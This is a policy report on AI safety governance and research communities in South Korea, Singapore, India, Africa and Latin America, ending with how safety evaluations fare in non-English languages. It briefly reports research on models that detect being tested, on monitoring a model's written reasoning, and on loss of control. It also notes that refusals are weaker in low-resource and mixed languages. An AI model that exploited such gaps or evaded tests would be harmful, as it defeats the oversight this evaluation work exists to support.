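Yoo (2026), in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, describes the law as the result of a rushed process "inspired partly by the EU AI Act". The resemblance is clearest in the rules on high-impact systems, which, like the EU's high-risk rules, depend on a system's purpose. The Korean rules cover ten fields, including health care, recruitment, loans and policing. A lawyer writing in iNews24 (*'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, 2026) says that software that corrects spelling in job applications would probably not be high-impact, but software that ranks the applicants could be, even if a manager formally makes the decision.

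Like the EU, South Korea also applies its law to foreign companies whose systems affect people in the country. Large foreign companies without a local office, such as those with a million daily South Korean users, must appoint a local representative. But the Act has no list of banned practices like the EU's, and most of its text is about promoting the industry.

Some South Korean businesses would like their country's rules to follow the EU's more closely. Cho reports in *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의* that the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, has asked for 19 changes. One would make a company responsible for managing the risks if it turns another firm's general-purpose tool into a high-impact one. The EU already has a similar rule. The businesses seem to prefer such a rule to uncertainty about who is liable.

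The high-impact rules have had little visible effect so far. In January the government thought no domestic service was covered, and by September companies had requested only about ten rulings, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026). The ministry aims to finish revising its guidelines in January 2027, when the first year of the grace period ends.

The AI Basic Act has also disappointed people who wanted more protection from present harms. In January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. Lee points out that the Act would have required the company only to label the images. Victims do have some protection under other South Korean laws, which make it a crime to produce such images for distribution.

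Members of the National Assembly have already tried to amend it. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counts nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the government designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This could close the gap below the computing threshold. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their agents may do.

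### South Korea's research and budget

The Act gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a legal basis, which its British and American counterparts lack. The Korean institute and Singapore's AI Safety Institute jointly tested whether agents could finish 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks without leaking data. Agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled the data, so a test that checked only the final result would have missed the problem.

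South Korean companies do some of the work on severe risks. Naver, which runs the country's main search engine and builds its own language models, published a safety framework in 2024 that covers both loss of control and misuse. Naver and Samsung were among the 16 companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish such frameworks.

The South Korean government has rejected calls to slow AI development. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister responsible for science, argued in September that a leading country can slow down but one trying to catch up cannot. He wanted to press the accelerator while keeping working brakes, according to Park (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지"*.

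Under the draft budget for 2027, South Korea's science ministry plans to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on AI safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1 (Park 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The ratio exaggerates the difference in priorities, because data centres cost far more than researchers do. The safety and trust budget is also about twice what the American institute will receive in 2026, but it has to cover safety and trust in general as well as any work on frontier models.

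### Singapore's voluntary tests

Singapore has no general AI law, but it has tried to make testing cheap and useful enough that companies will do it voluntarily. In 2022 the government launched AI Verify, a set of software tests and checklists that a company can use to assess its own system for qualities such as fairness, explainability and robustness. The company can show the results to its customers, but the government does not certify the system as safe. In 2023 Singapore made the software open-source and set up a foundation to develop it, with members including Google, IBM and Microsoft.

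AI Verify was designed for older systems, such as those that classify loan applicants. In 2024 the foundation released Project Moonshot, which tests language models with benchmarks and red-teaming. The government has also published voluntary frameworks for generative AI and, in January 2026, for AI agents. These tools mostly serve the many companies in Singapore, such as banks and hospitals, that put AI into products. They are less useful for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release, a decision usually made by a company in another country.

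Careless companies can skip any voluntary test. Singapore is betting that customers will ask for the results, as they do with accounting audits. That could work for banks, which have regulators and reputations to worry about, but probably not for a fraudster who uses an open-weight model.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The meeting took place two months after the Paris summit, where governments had argued about safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped organise the Singapore meeting, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

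*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides technical AI safety research into three areas and leaves out policy. Assessment means measuring how severe and how likely a harm is, development means designing systems to be trustworthy, and control means monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two professors from Tsinghua University, drafted the consensus, and the participants commented on it over several rounds. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, among others, and from the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes. The final document lists them as contributors in their individual capacities, and their views do not necessarily represent those of their employers.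 Nobody signed it as they would a treaty, and the participants' governments did not commit themselves to anything.

The draft drew mainly on the International AI Safety Report and on existing research agendas, many of them from American and British organisations. Singapore therefore changed little in the field's agenda, but it provided a place where Chinese and American researchers could endorse the same list. It could do this partly because it has good relations with both countries and no frontier developer of its own to protect.

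Song and colleagues also explain why competitors might cooperate. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash harms confidence in flying generally. AI developers could similarly share methods for assessing risk without giving away much of a commercial advantage. The comparison is limited because aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, while few governments can stop the use of an unsafe AI model. Agreeing on who should pay for research is also harder than agreeing that a topic deserves it.

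A second meeting, in May 2026, led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) add a fourth area, societal resilience, because they think the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. This area includes patching security flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also give more space to existing harms, such as sexual images of children and chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, and call for evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

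A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. For example, an agent should have only the permissions it needs, and people should be able to interrupt it and trace its actions to an identity. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, recommends similar precautions. Employees of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei were among the contributors. China is outside the Network, so Singapore's meetings are one of the few places where Chinese experts can work on such details with the Network's members.

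### Singapore's researchers and neighbours

Singapore's universities do most of its technical safety research. Researchers from Nanyang Technological University, the National University of Singapore and Singapore Management University contributed to the consensus. The Singapore AI Safety Hub is a base for people working on severe risks. The community is large for a city of about six million people, though it depends a good deal on the state.

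Singapore has also spread its approach to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). At a meeting in Singapore in February 2024, ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics that draws heavily on Singapore's own voluntary framework. A supplement on generative AI followed in 2025. A binding rule would have been very hard to agree on, because ASEAN usually makes decisions by consensus and its members are as different as Singapore, Laos and Myanmar.

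The guide is mainly about companies that use AI responsibly, but criminal use is one of the region's most urgent problems. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the policy researcher Jam Kraprayoon described the scam centres of Myanmar and Cambodia, where hundreds of thousands of people work. Better models could help the gangs behind them clone voices and automate messages. He argued that cyber evaluations should draw on local knowledge of how such criminals operate. An evaluation built around an attack on an American company's network could easily miss their methods.

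### India's guidelines and institute

India has no law on advanced AI. In March 2024 its IT ministry told companies to get the government's permission before releasing untested models, but it withdrew the requirement within two weeks, after start-ups and investors objected. The AI Governance Guidelines that the ministry published in November 2025 are much less strict, and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The committee that drafted them, led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, concluded that existing laws could deal with most of the risks for now.

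India's AI guidelines rely mostly on voluntary commitments. They recommend a national database of AI incidents and an assessment of risks specific to India. They mention loss of control but focus more on deepfakes, discrimination and harm to vulnerable groups. The country's clearest binding rules also concern deepfakes, and have required online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video since February 2026.

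India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025, with a hub-and-spoke design. The hub is part of the government's IndiaAI Mission, which chooses the subjects and coordinates the work, and the spokes are the universities, companies and other partners that do the research. Early projects include detecting deepfakes, reducing bias, and "machine unlearning", which aims to remove particular information from a trained model.

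This design lets India use experts who already have jobs, laboratories and students across the country, and it is cheaper than hiring 100 people in New Delhi. However, such an institute would struggle to test models before release as the British one does, with a single security-cleared team that has perhaps two weeks to test a secret model. If a developer offered India early access, the hub would have to decide which university should receive the model and who would be responsible if it leaked.

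### Use before catastrophe

The Indian government showed its preference for inclusion at the New Delhi summit. Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026) describes how India presented AI as a tool for development. One project on show, FarmerChat, gives spoken advice to small farmers in 15 languages. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, called this focus on practical impact a "third way", distinct from American innovation and European regulation.

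There is a reasonable argument for these priorities. Hundreds of millions of Indians could benefit from better advice on farming, health or education, and they would lose some of that benefit if it were delayed. An assistant that recommends the wrong pesticide because it misunderstands Marathi is already a safety problem. The models most likely to cause a catastrophe come from American and Chinese companies, over which India has little influence.

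The last point can also support the opposite conclusion. India would suffer as much as anyone from a large cyber attack or an engineered pandemic made possible by AI, wherever the model was built. The more its farmers, clinics and banks depend on foreign models, the more it needs people who can tell when those models are unsafe. India could also fund research on severe risks without giving up wider use of AI, since a team of 50 evaluators would cost very little compared with a national AI programme.

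### Are Indian voices missing?

A common complaint is that Indians have had little say in AI safety, although India has more people than any other country. When the researcher Chinasa Okolo introduced the Brookings panel, she said the field often puts Western perspectives and technical risks first. Her panel was meant to help correct this, but it had speakers on Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Southeast Asia and Oceania and none on India.

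The lists of contributors to the Singapore Consensus also support the complaint. The 2025 edition names no Indian institution. The 2026 edition has more than 100 contributors, of whom only two work for Indian institutions: an official from the IT ministry and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research group based in Goa. The lists show employers rather than nationalities, so this count leaves out Indians who work at universities and companies abroad.

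India's output in the Georgetown count grew almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024, but that count uses the broad sense of AI safety, and few of the Indian articles are highly cited. Few Indian researchers are in the organisations and meetings that decide which severe risks to study, and more papers on bias or explainability will not necessarily change that.

### What each country kept, dropped and added

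The table compares the four with the British institute and the EU's AI Act.

| Country | Kept | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | An institute, guidance on testing | Fines and binding duties on developers | A duty on the state to promote AI, an international code |
| South Korea | An institute, a computing threshold, rules on sensitive uses | Bans on particular practices, large fines | A basis in law for the institute, a grace period |
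| Singapore | An institute, the technical research agenda | A general AI law | Free testing tools, meetings that include China |
| India | An institute, coordinated from a hub | Binding duties on frontier developers, a single testing team | A focus on inclusion and development |

None of the four countries has rejected AI safety in the narrow sense. Loss of control, or something close to it, appears in Japan's international code, the Singapore Consensus and India's guidelines, and South Korea's Article 32 is broad enough to cover it. But these commitments have required very little of governments and companies. When precautions might slow local industry, Japan, Singapore and India have made them voluntary, and South Korea has postponed the penalties.

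All four countries found testing the easiest part to keep, and each has adapted it to its own needs. Japan wants its institute to look for threats to national security, Singapore gives companies tools to test their own products, and India pays universities to work on deepfakes and bias. Only South Korea could soon punish a developer for ignoring the risks of a frontier model. Penalties could begin in January 2027 at the earliest, and officials have said they may extend the grace period.

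## What has taken hold in Africa and Latin America?

Courses, student groups and fellowships on AI safety have started in several African and Latin American cities, but most are new and have few paid staff. Legislation has spread further. Peru has binding rules on AI, and Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico have bills, all modelled on the EU's AI Act. No Latin American university has a laboratory for technical safety in the narrow sense, and no government in the region runs an AI safety institute.

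### Buenos Aires and the programmes that closed

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub is probably the largest AI safety community in Latin America. Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded it around the University of Buenos Aires, and by mid-2026 it had about 200 members and was still growing. Newcomers can take an in-person course, run with BlueDot Impact, and then join weekly workshops where members reimplement recent safety papers. A six-month scholarship, AI Safety Argentina, provides a mentor and a stipend, so students can go from a first course to a first paper without leaving the city.

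Members have published on some of the central topics in technical safety, including whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and AI debate, where two models argue for opposing answers so that a less capable judge can choose between them. They have also built a toolkit to make tests of AI models on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons more robust, and looked for weaknesses in a proposed moratorium on superintelligence. Much of this work came out of hackathons run by Apart Research or appeared at workshops, so the count of papers at the three big conferences leaves it out.

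A hackathon lasts a few days, which is enough time to try an idea on a few examples but rarely enough for a large experiment, and the participants then go back to their degrees or jobs. A university laboratory could continue the work for years. Latin American universities have strong groups in machine learning and language processing, but a Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's safety work in 2026 found no group devoted to interpretability, scalable oversight or dangerous capabilities. The Federal University of Goiás in Brazil comes closest, with MiJaBench, a test of chatbots' safeguards in Portuguese and English.

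Two of Latin America's best-known programmes have closed. Condor Camp, a Brazilian project, looked for university students who might work on catastrophic risks, and the AI Futures Fellowship was based at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. The region's oldest programmes date only from 2022, so there are few senior people to supervise newcomers. Some potential supervisors work abroad, including Clarissa Rios Rojas, a Peruvian researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

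The Buenos Aires hub may have lasted because its members live in the same city and meet every week. They could keep meeting if a grant ended, whereas a camp or fellowship needs new funding for each intake. This is a guess from three cases, and the hub might still close.

Smaller active groups include AI Safety Brazil, which covers issues ranging from bias to catastrophe, and CEGIA, also Brazilian, which brings safety into policy debates. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) also mentions impactRIO in Brazil and AI Safety Colombia, which do research and run courses and events.

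### Kenya, Cape Town and Nigeria

In Kenya, the ILINA Program runs seminars and fellowships for Africans starting careers in AI safety research. One of its junior scholars, Grace Chege, has studied what openly available models mean for technical safety work in Africa. African researchers can examine these models without asking developers for access, but they depend on foreign companies to keep releasing them.

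Cape Town has at least two AI safety groups. AI Safety Cape Town does research and runs fellowships, workshops and regular meetups, according to Okolo. The University of Cape Town hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which works more on local problems.

There are no reliable public figures for these groups' staff or output. An organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, thought that about ten people at most worked on AI safety in Africa, most of them alongside another job. Readers then pointed out a centre the organiser had not heard of, so the true number is probably somewhat higher. The organiser helps run courses in Nigeria for researchers and policymakers. Most of them had never come across the arguments about catastrophic risk, and they usually asked why nobody had brought them these arguments before.

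The groups recruit from a very small research community. Okolo puts African researchers' share of publications at AI conferences below 0.05%. Africa's share of the world's population, about 17%, is more than 300 times as large. If African researchers' share of safety papers were similar to their share of AI publications, they would have written about one of the 2,328 safety papers counted at the three leading machine-learning conferences.

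African governments have been more active than these numbers suggest. Okolo lists 14 countries with national AI strategies, and the African Union has published continent-wide strategies. Kenya also belongs to the Network. Its special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, told an audience in New Delhi that the "global north" of AI is really two countries and a few companies, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). By that definition, Germany would be outside the global north along with Kenya.

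Thigo also wants AI safety to cover environmental damage, bias and misinformation. The Network works mainly on testing methods, so its seat there gives Kenya little chance to raise most of these concerns. The seat could still be useful if Kenya sent people who can run evaluations, and ILINA is an obvious place to find them.

### Advice from an organiser in Brazil

In 2023 someone who had worked on Condor Camp wrote advice for people starting AI safety groups in lower- and middle-income countries, drawing on the camp and on conversations with dozens of people running similar projects. The organiser recommended starting small, for example by teaching a few colleagues, asking experienced people for criticism early, and approaching ministers only after building a track record. Many newcomers wanted to begin with a think tank or lobbying instead.

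The main reason for caution was that a bad first impression is hard to undo where no field exists yet. An official who receives an amateurish proposal about AI risk can easily turn to one of the many other groups that want to talk about AI. After the collapse of FTX and several scandals in the effective altruism movement, the organiser heard that professors in Brazil, India and Mexico were warning students that AI safety was like a doomsday cult. Students in São Paulo had no nearby equivalent of the Oxford institute that a student in Britain could cite in reply.

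Gaps in funding also did more damage in these countries. Young people there more often help pay their family's bills, and many feel they will get few chances at a career. By the time money returned, some months after the FTX crisis, some organisers had already left. A modest salary guaranteed for three years might therefore keep more people in the field than a larger grant for one year.

A popular programme can still fail to meet its own goals. The organiser had met people who were persuaded by the arguments about AI risk, moved abroad to train in safety research and ended up helping companies make AI more capable. The programme may also have made little difference to the most talented students, who might have found opportunities abroad anyway.

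This advice rests on one person's experience and a good deal of anecdote, and Condor Camp has since closed. The organiser also admitted that caution might be the wrong policy if the chance to influence the debate was about to pass. The Buenos Aires hub has roughly followed the advice, building its research on a foundation of courses. But Latin American legislators wrote their AI bills before local groups had matured, and the bills contain almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

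### Laws on the European model

The five main Latin American texts all cite the AI Act as a reference. The table compares them with it.

| Place | Text | Status | Risk tiers and prohibited uses | Computing threshold | Duties on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | In force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | PL 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate only | Yes | No | No |
| Chile | Boletín 16821-19 | Bill | Yes | No | No |
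| Colombia | PL 043/2025 | Government bill | Yes | No | No |
| Mexico | "Traffic light" bill led by the ruling party, Morena | Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Peru | Law 31814 and its 2025 regulation | In force | Yes | No | No |

Under the tiers in Brazil's bill, a tool that sorts a company's internal documents would have few obligations, while one that selects job applicants or approves loans would have many, according to Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026). Before using some high-risk systems, a company might have to assess whether they could discriminate, invade privacy or endanger people. It might also have to show which data and criteria led to a decision.

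The bill bans uses classed as an excessive risk. Brasil 247's *Regulamentação da IA deve ser votada na Câmara* lists autonomous weapons, systems meant to produce or spread sexual material involving children, and the use of personality traits to predict crime. The ban on predicting crime this way closely follows the AI Act. The ban on autonomous weapons, which Peru also has, is a local addition, since the AI Act does not apply to military systems. It is the provision in the five texts that comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk.

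Leaving out the rules on frontier models is partly reasonable, because practically all the models those rules would cover are foreign, and a developer could stop selling in a small country whose orders were expensive to comply with. That argument is stronger for Peru than for Brazil. OpenAI would be reluctant to give up the Brazilian market, which has the third-largest number of ChatGPT users after the United States and India, according to OpenAI figures cited by Diniz and Redondo (2026) in *REGULAR A INTELIGÊNCIA ARTIFICIAL SEM SUFOCAR O FUTURO*. A country with less bargaining power could ask for something easier to provide, such as copies of the incident reports that developers already have to send to Brussels.

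### Brazil's stalled bill

PL 2338 is the most detailed of the bills, and its drafters held about a dozen public hearings. It mentions general-purpose models and "systemic risk", and Article 42 covers reporting of serious incidents. But the bill has no separate tier for the most capable models, so the term "systemic risk" has much less effect in the Brazilian text than in the European one.

Brazil's Senate approved the AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). It stalled there because deputies disagreed with parts of the Senate's text (Diário do Nordeste, *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso*). In May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he would work for a committee vote by 9 June, but on that day he postponed it to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia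 votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the October elections, leaving AI in what Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) called a "legal limbo".

On 5 November, after the elections, deputies were still waiting for the opinion of the bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, and the vote had no date, according to Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. Any change by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate, so Ribeiro wants a compromise that both houses accept in advance. On 3 December the Chamber passed a different technology bill, about competition among large digital platforms, by 311 votes to 160 (The Rio Times, *Brazil Lower House Passes Big Tech Rules*, 2026).

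PL 2338 also has competition from two other bills. PL 762/2026, introduced in February 2026, would focus on sectors where a mistake can kill people or deprive them of rights or essential services. President Lula sent Congress a third bill, which MLex's *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress* identifies as 6237/2025. It would create a national system to coordinate AI development and oversight, and it leaves the most sensitive restrictions to the broader bill, according to The Brazilian Report's *Lula presents Congress with AI bill*.

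Loss of control has now at least come up in the debate. On 11 November Ribeiro said that leaders of large AI companies were worried about it and that some companies had trouble controlling their own systems (Correio Braziliense, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*, 2026). He also wants rules that the authorities can update often, because ordinary legislation cannot keep up with AI. This could let Brazil add duties on frontier models later without passing another bill through both houses.

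### A Brazilian institute on paper

Two organisations in Rio de Janeiro, the international relations think tank CEBRI and the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio), have proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute (AISO) for Brazil. The institute would give technical advice, promote shared testing methods and cooperate with foreign bodies, according to ITS Rio's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*. People from several sectors would govern it independently, and it would not duplicate the work of existing regulators.

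The proposal treats the institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere as a "first wave" concerned mostly with reducing risk. CEBRI argues that the Paris summit established an approach with more emphasis on innovation, competitiveness and sustainability, and that Brazil could lead by combining the two approaches. A session on AISO at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, addressed how developing countries could follow their own priorities instead of adapting the models of leading technology nations (IGF's *AI Safety Institutes 2.0* (2025)).

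Combining safety and opportunity makes sense for a country that uses far more AI than it builds. A ministry deciding whether to put a chatbot in public clinics needs to know both the possible benefits and the risks. But promoting AI can conflict with testing it. An institute that had encouraged the ministry to buy the chatbot would have a reason to play down faults it found later, so AISO would probably need separate teams for the two jobs.

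In mid-2026 AISO still had no legal mandate or budget. Brazil had also said at the Paris summit that it would set up a safety institute focused on environmental uses of AI, but no such body was operating. PL 2338 could have created and funded one, much as South Korea's AI Basic Act gave that country's institute a legal basis.

### Joining, building or reworking

The Brazilian researcher who mapped the region describes three strategies people there have adopted: joining foreign institutions, building separate capacity, and reworking foreign ideas.

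Joining a foreign institution is usually an individual's quickest way into the field, because it provides mentors, colleagues and a salary, but the region loses people who could have trained the next group. Someone who looked at career options for young Chileans found that many preferred local projects, but that most of the best opportunities to reduce risk were in the United States, China, Britain or the EU. Emigrants can still be useful to the countries they left. Several Latin Americans, for example, have brought the perspective of "middle powers" to policy institutes abroad.

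Separate capacity means owning models and computers, on the theory that a country cannot shape technology it does not own. Examples include the Chilean-led model LatamGPT and Brazil's plan to move confidential government data to a state-controlled cloud service, at a cost of more than a billion reais (about $180 million) through 2027. Mondaq's *Soberana AI promises and challenges for Brazil* also describes a proposed supercomputer, meant to put Brazil among the top five countries for processing power. The cloud service alone would cost more than 200 times what Coefficient Giving is thought to have spent to build up AI safety in the region.

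Owning a model does not make it safe, and the Brazilian researcher found no red-teaming results or systematic safety evaluations for LatamGPT. The model is unlikely to be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but a school or clinic that wanted to use it would still need to know how it handles harmful requests.

The researcher prefers the third strategy and calls it *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. Brazilian modernists of the 1920s used the word for absorbing foreign art and making it their own, rather than imitating or rejecting it. MiJaBench is the clearest example, because it applies red-teaming, a method that frontier developers use, to abuse of minority groups in Portuguese. Results like these are also useful abroad, and people who know the language and the society are best placed to get them. FGV's one-day event in Rio, *AI Safety from the Global Majority*, had a similar aim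 on a smaller scale, with workshops on the risks of particular technologies in local conditions.

By this standard the region's AI laws are mostly imitation. AISO could be a real reworking if it tested for dangers that foreign institutes overlook, but a new name and a second mission would not be enough. Reworking ideas also takes years of steady effort, which a group that depends on one short grant after another may never manage. According to one Brazilian who works on AI's effects, a more basic problem is that the country has not decided what it wants from AI, so debates about regulation, strategy and misinformation get mixed up and newcomers cannot tell where to contribute.

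### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many critics in both regions doubt that catastrophic risk deserves any place in their countries' debates. Okolo writes that Western work on AI safety often favours "abstract future scenarios" over pressing harms to marginalised communities. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further, arguing that talk of extinction takes attention, money and legitimacy away from work on systems already doing damage. Diniz and Redondo give an example of such damage from the Brazilian charity SaferNet, which identified 16 cases of sexual deepfakes made within schools, with at least 72 victims, all under 18.

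Legislation offers little support for the stronger claim that catastrophic risk has crowded out other concerns in Latin American parliaments. All five of the region's texts deal with discrimination, privacy and similar harms, and none has a provision on loss of control.

The critics have a stronger case that safety courses in the region divert people from work on deepfakes than that they divert money. Most of the donors who pay for the courses want to prevent catastrophes, so their money would probably not go to the victims of deepfakes if the courses closed. But the students might otherwise have worked on deepfakes, and losing even a handful of researchers matters in a country that has few.

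One reply is that the two sides partly fear the same thing. *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper from Prague and elsewhere, describes people gradually losing influence as AI takes over work in the economy and the state. The Brazilian researcher sees in this an old Latin American worry that countries will come to depend on foreign technology until they can no longer make important decisions for themselves. The organiser in Ibadan similarly argues that in African countries with weak regulators and governments that are already buying surveillance tools, human oversight of AI could weaken sooner than in richer countries.

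The two worries overlap, but a country can reduce one without reducing the other. Dependency means that one country's people lose influence to another country's companies. In gradual disempowerment, people everywhere lose influence to AI systems, including people in the countries that built them. If Brazil replaced American software with its own and used it to decide welfare claims without any officials, it would become less dependent, but its citizens would lose influence. A rule that an official must decide every claim would protect human control even if all the software were American.

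The reply also covers only slow losses of control, so it gives a critic no reason to care about, for example, tests of whether AI could help someone make biological weapons. The simpler argument for those tests is that an engineered pandemic would reach Lagos and Lima as well as London, and hospitals in Lagos and Lima would probably cope less well. The two sides are more likely to agree on research into slow loss of control. Both could support a study of how often judges or welfare officials overrule the software that advises them, and whether they do so less each year.

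### The Global South network

At the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, research and civil society groups launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founding partners are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and International Innovation Corps. Groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America have joined them. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have a safety institute soon. She thinks local groups can fill some of the gap because they work close to where people use AI and can see harms that laboratory tests miss.

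The network announced five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages;
- a classification of harms related to gender, to support a database of incidents;
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems;
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs;
- tests of whether AI tools for health information meet the needs of doctors and other clinicians.

All of these projects are AI safety work in the broad sense, and none is about loss of control or weapons. The launch session was billed as a "Global South AI Safety Research Network", but the founders chose "trustworthy" for the network's name, a word that describes the projects better.

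Some of the harms the speakers described would be hard for developers in California to find. Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Language Hub, warned that a farming tool with a male voice could lead to more violence against women in places with high gender inequality, according to Digital Watch. The tool would get full marks on a standard benchmark if its advice about crops was correct. Finding out whether the voice matters would require interviews with the families who use the tool, which a local group can do far more easily than a developer.

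Natasha Crampton of Microsoft pointed out that careful work with one community does not automatically carry over to thousands of languages and cultures, and that somebody has to repeat it as the models change. Another speaker, Balaraman Ravindran of the Madras centre, noted that several safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa and China. He urged them to coordinate and to choose problems that need work across borders. Most of these countries have so few specialists that the same people could easily end up attending every network's meetings.

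The guidance on buying AI may be the most useful of the five projects. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the meeting that companies face no penalty for being unsafe. Even without a law that lets it fine a developer in San Francisco, a health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot that fails a test in its patients' languages. That threat is credible only if the ministry can afford an alternative, so small countries would do better to agree on the same test and buy together.

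## Do safety methods made for English work in other languages?

Safety methods made for English work only partly in other languages. A model trained mostly on English examples to refuse harmful requests will usually refuse many of them in other languages too, but often fewer than in English. The gap now seems small in some of the best closed models. It has been larger in many open-weight models and in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing AI. The gap is hard to measure because a poor test can show a difference that does not exist or miss a real one.

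### Why refusals may not carry over

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with good responses, most of them in English. The model might learn a general idea of harm, which would also apply in Hindi. Or it might learn something closer to a list of English phrases to refuse, in which case it would not refuse a Swahili request with the same meaning.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the patterns inside models that are associated with safety in English, even when the prompts were adapted to the local culture. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the weak connection causes harmful answers.

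Many people also mix languages, such as Hindi and English, within a sentence. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) report in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, a summary of their group's own studies, that safeguards are much weaker on mixed text. They attribute this to the model giving less weight to the words that signal harm.

A model can also seem safe in a language because it barely understands it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that an older model, Aya 101, gave harmful answers 35 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension rate in Yoruba was only 28%. GPT-4o Mini, which understood Yoruba better, gave harmful answers to 18% of the English prompts and 41% of the Yoruba ones. A model like Aya 101 could become more dangerous in Yoruba as its comprehension improves.

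### How a test can go wrong

To compare languages, testers translate a set of harmful prompts and ask native speakers to check the translations. They give every version to the same model and compare how often it gives unsafe answers, or how often it refuses, in each language. A careful test also includes harmless prompts, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. People can score the answers, but when there are thousands of them in ten languages, most testers use another AI model.

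Mistakes in translation and grading can create a false difference between languages. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in both English and Swahili. Translation errors turn 20 of the 200 Swahili prompts into harmless questions, which the model rightly answers. The grader then misses one in nine of the Swahili refusals because they are polite and come late in the answer. The measured Swahili refusal rate would be 72%.

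| Invented example | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 | 200 |
| Still harmful after translation | 200 | 180 |
| Refused by the model (90%) | 180 | 162 |
| Refusals the grader recognises | 180 | 144 |
| Reported refusal rate | 90% | 72% |

The test reports a gap of 18 points, although the model treats both languages alike.

Errors can also hide a real gap. If the model refused only 140 of 200 properly translated prompts, but the grader counted 40 harmful answers as refusals because they opened with a warning, the reported refusal rate would again be 90%.

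Both kinds of grading error occurred in a test by the Network's members. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the grader marked a Swahili answer as no refusal even though it began with the words for "Sorry, I can't". In Farsi, the grader missed refusals unless they came at the very start. On one set of 400 Japanese answers, human annotators found 81 unacceptable but the grader found only 41, so the model appeared safe about 90% of the time rather than about 80%.

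A grader can judge the same answer differently depending on the language it is written in. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) kept the grader and its instructions fixed and translated the answers into English. The grader then labelled more of the Igbo and Swahili answers harmful. It may have overlooked harm in the originals, or the translation may have made them sound worse. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) found that GPT-4o, a popular grader, is biased toward text that reads like a translation, most strongly in low-resource languages.

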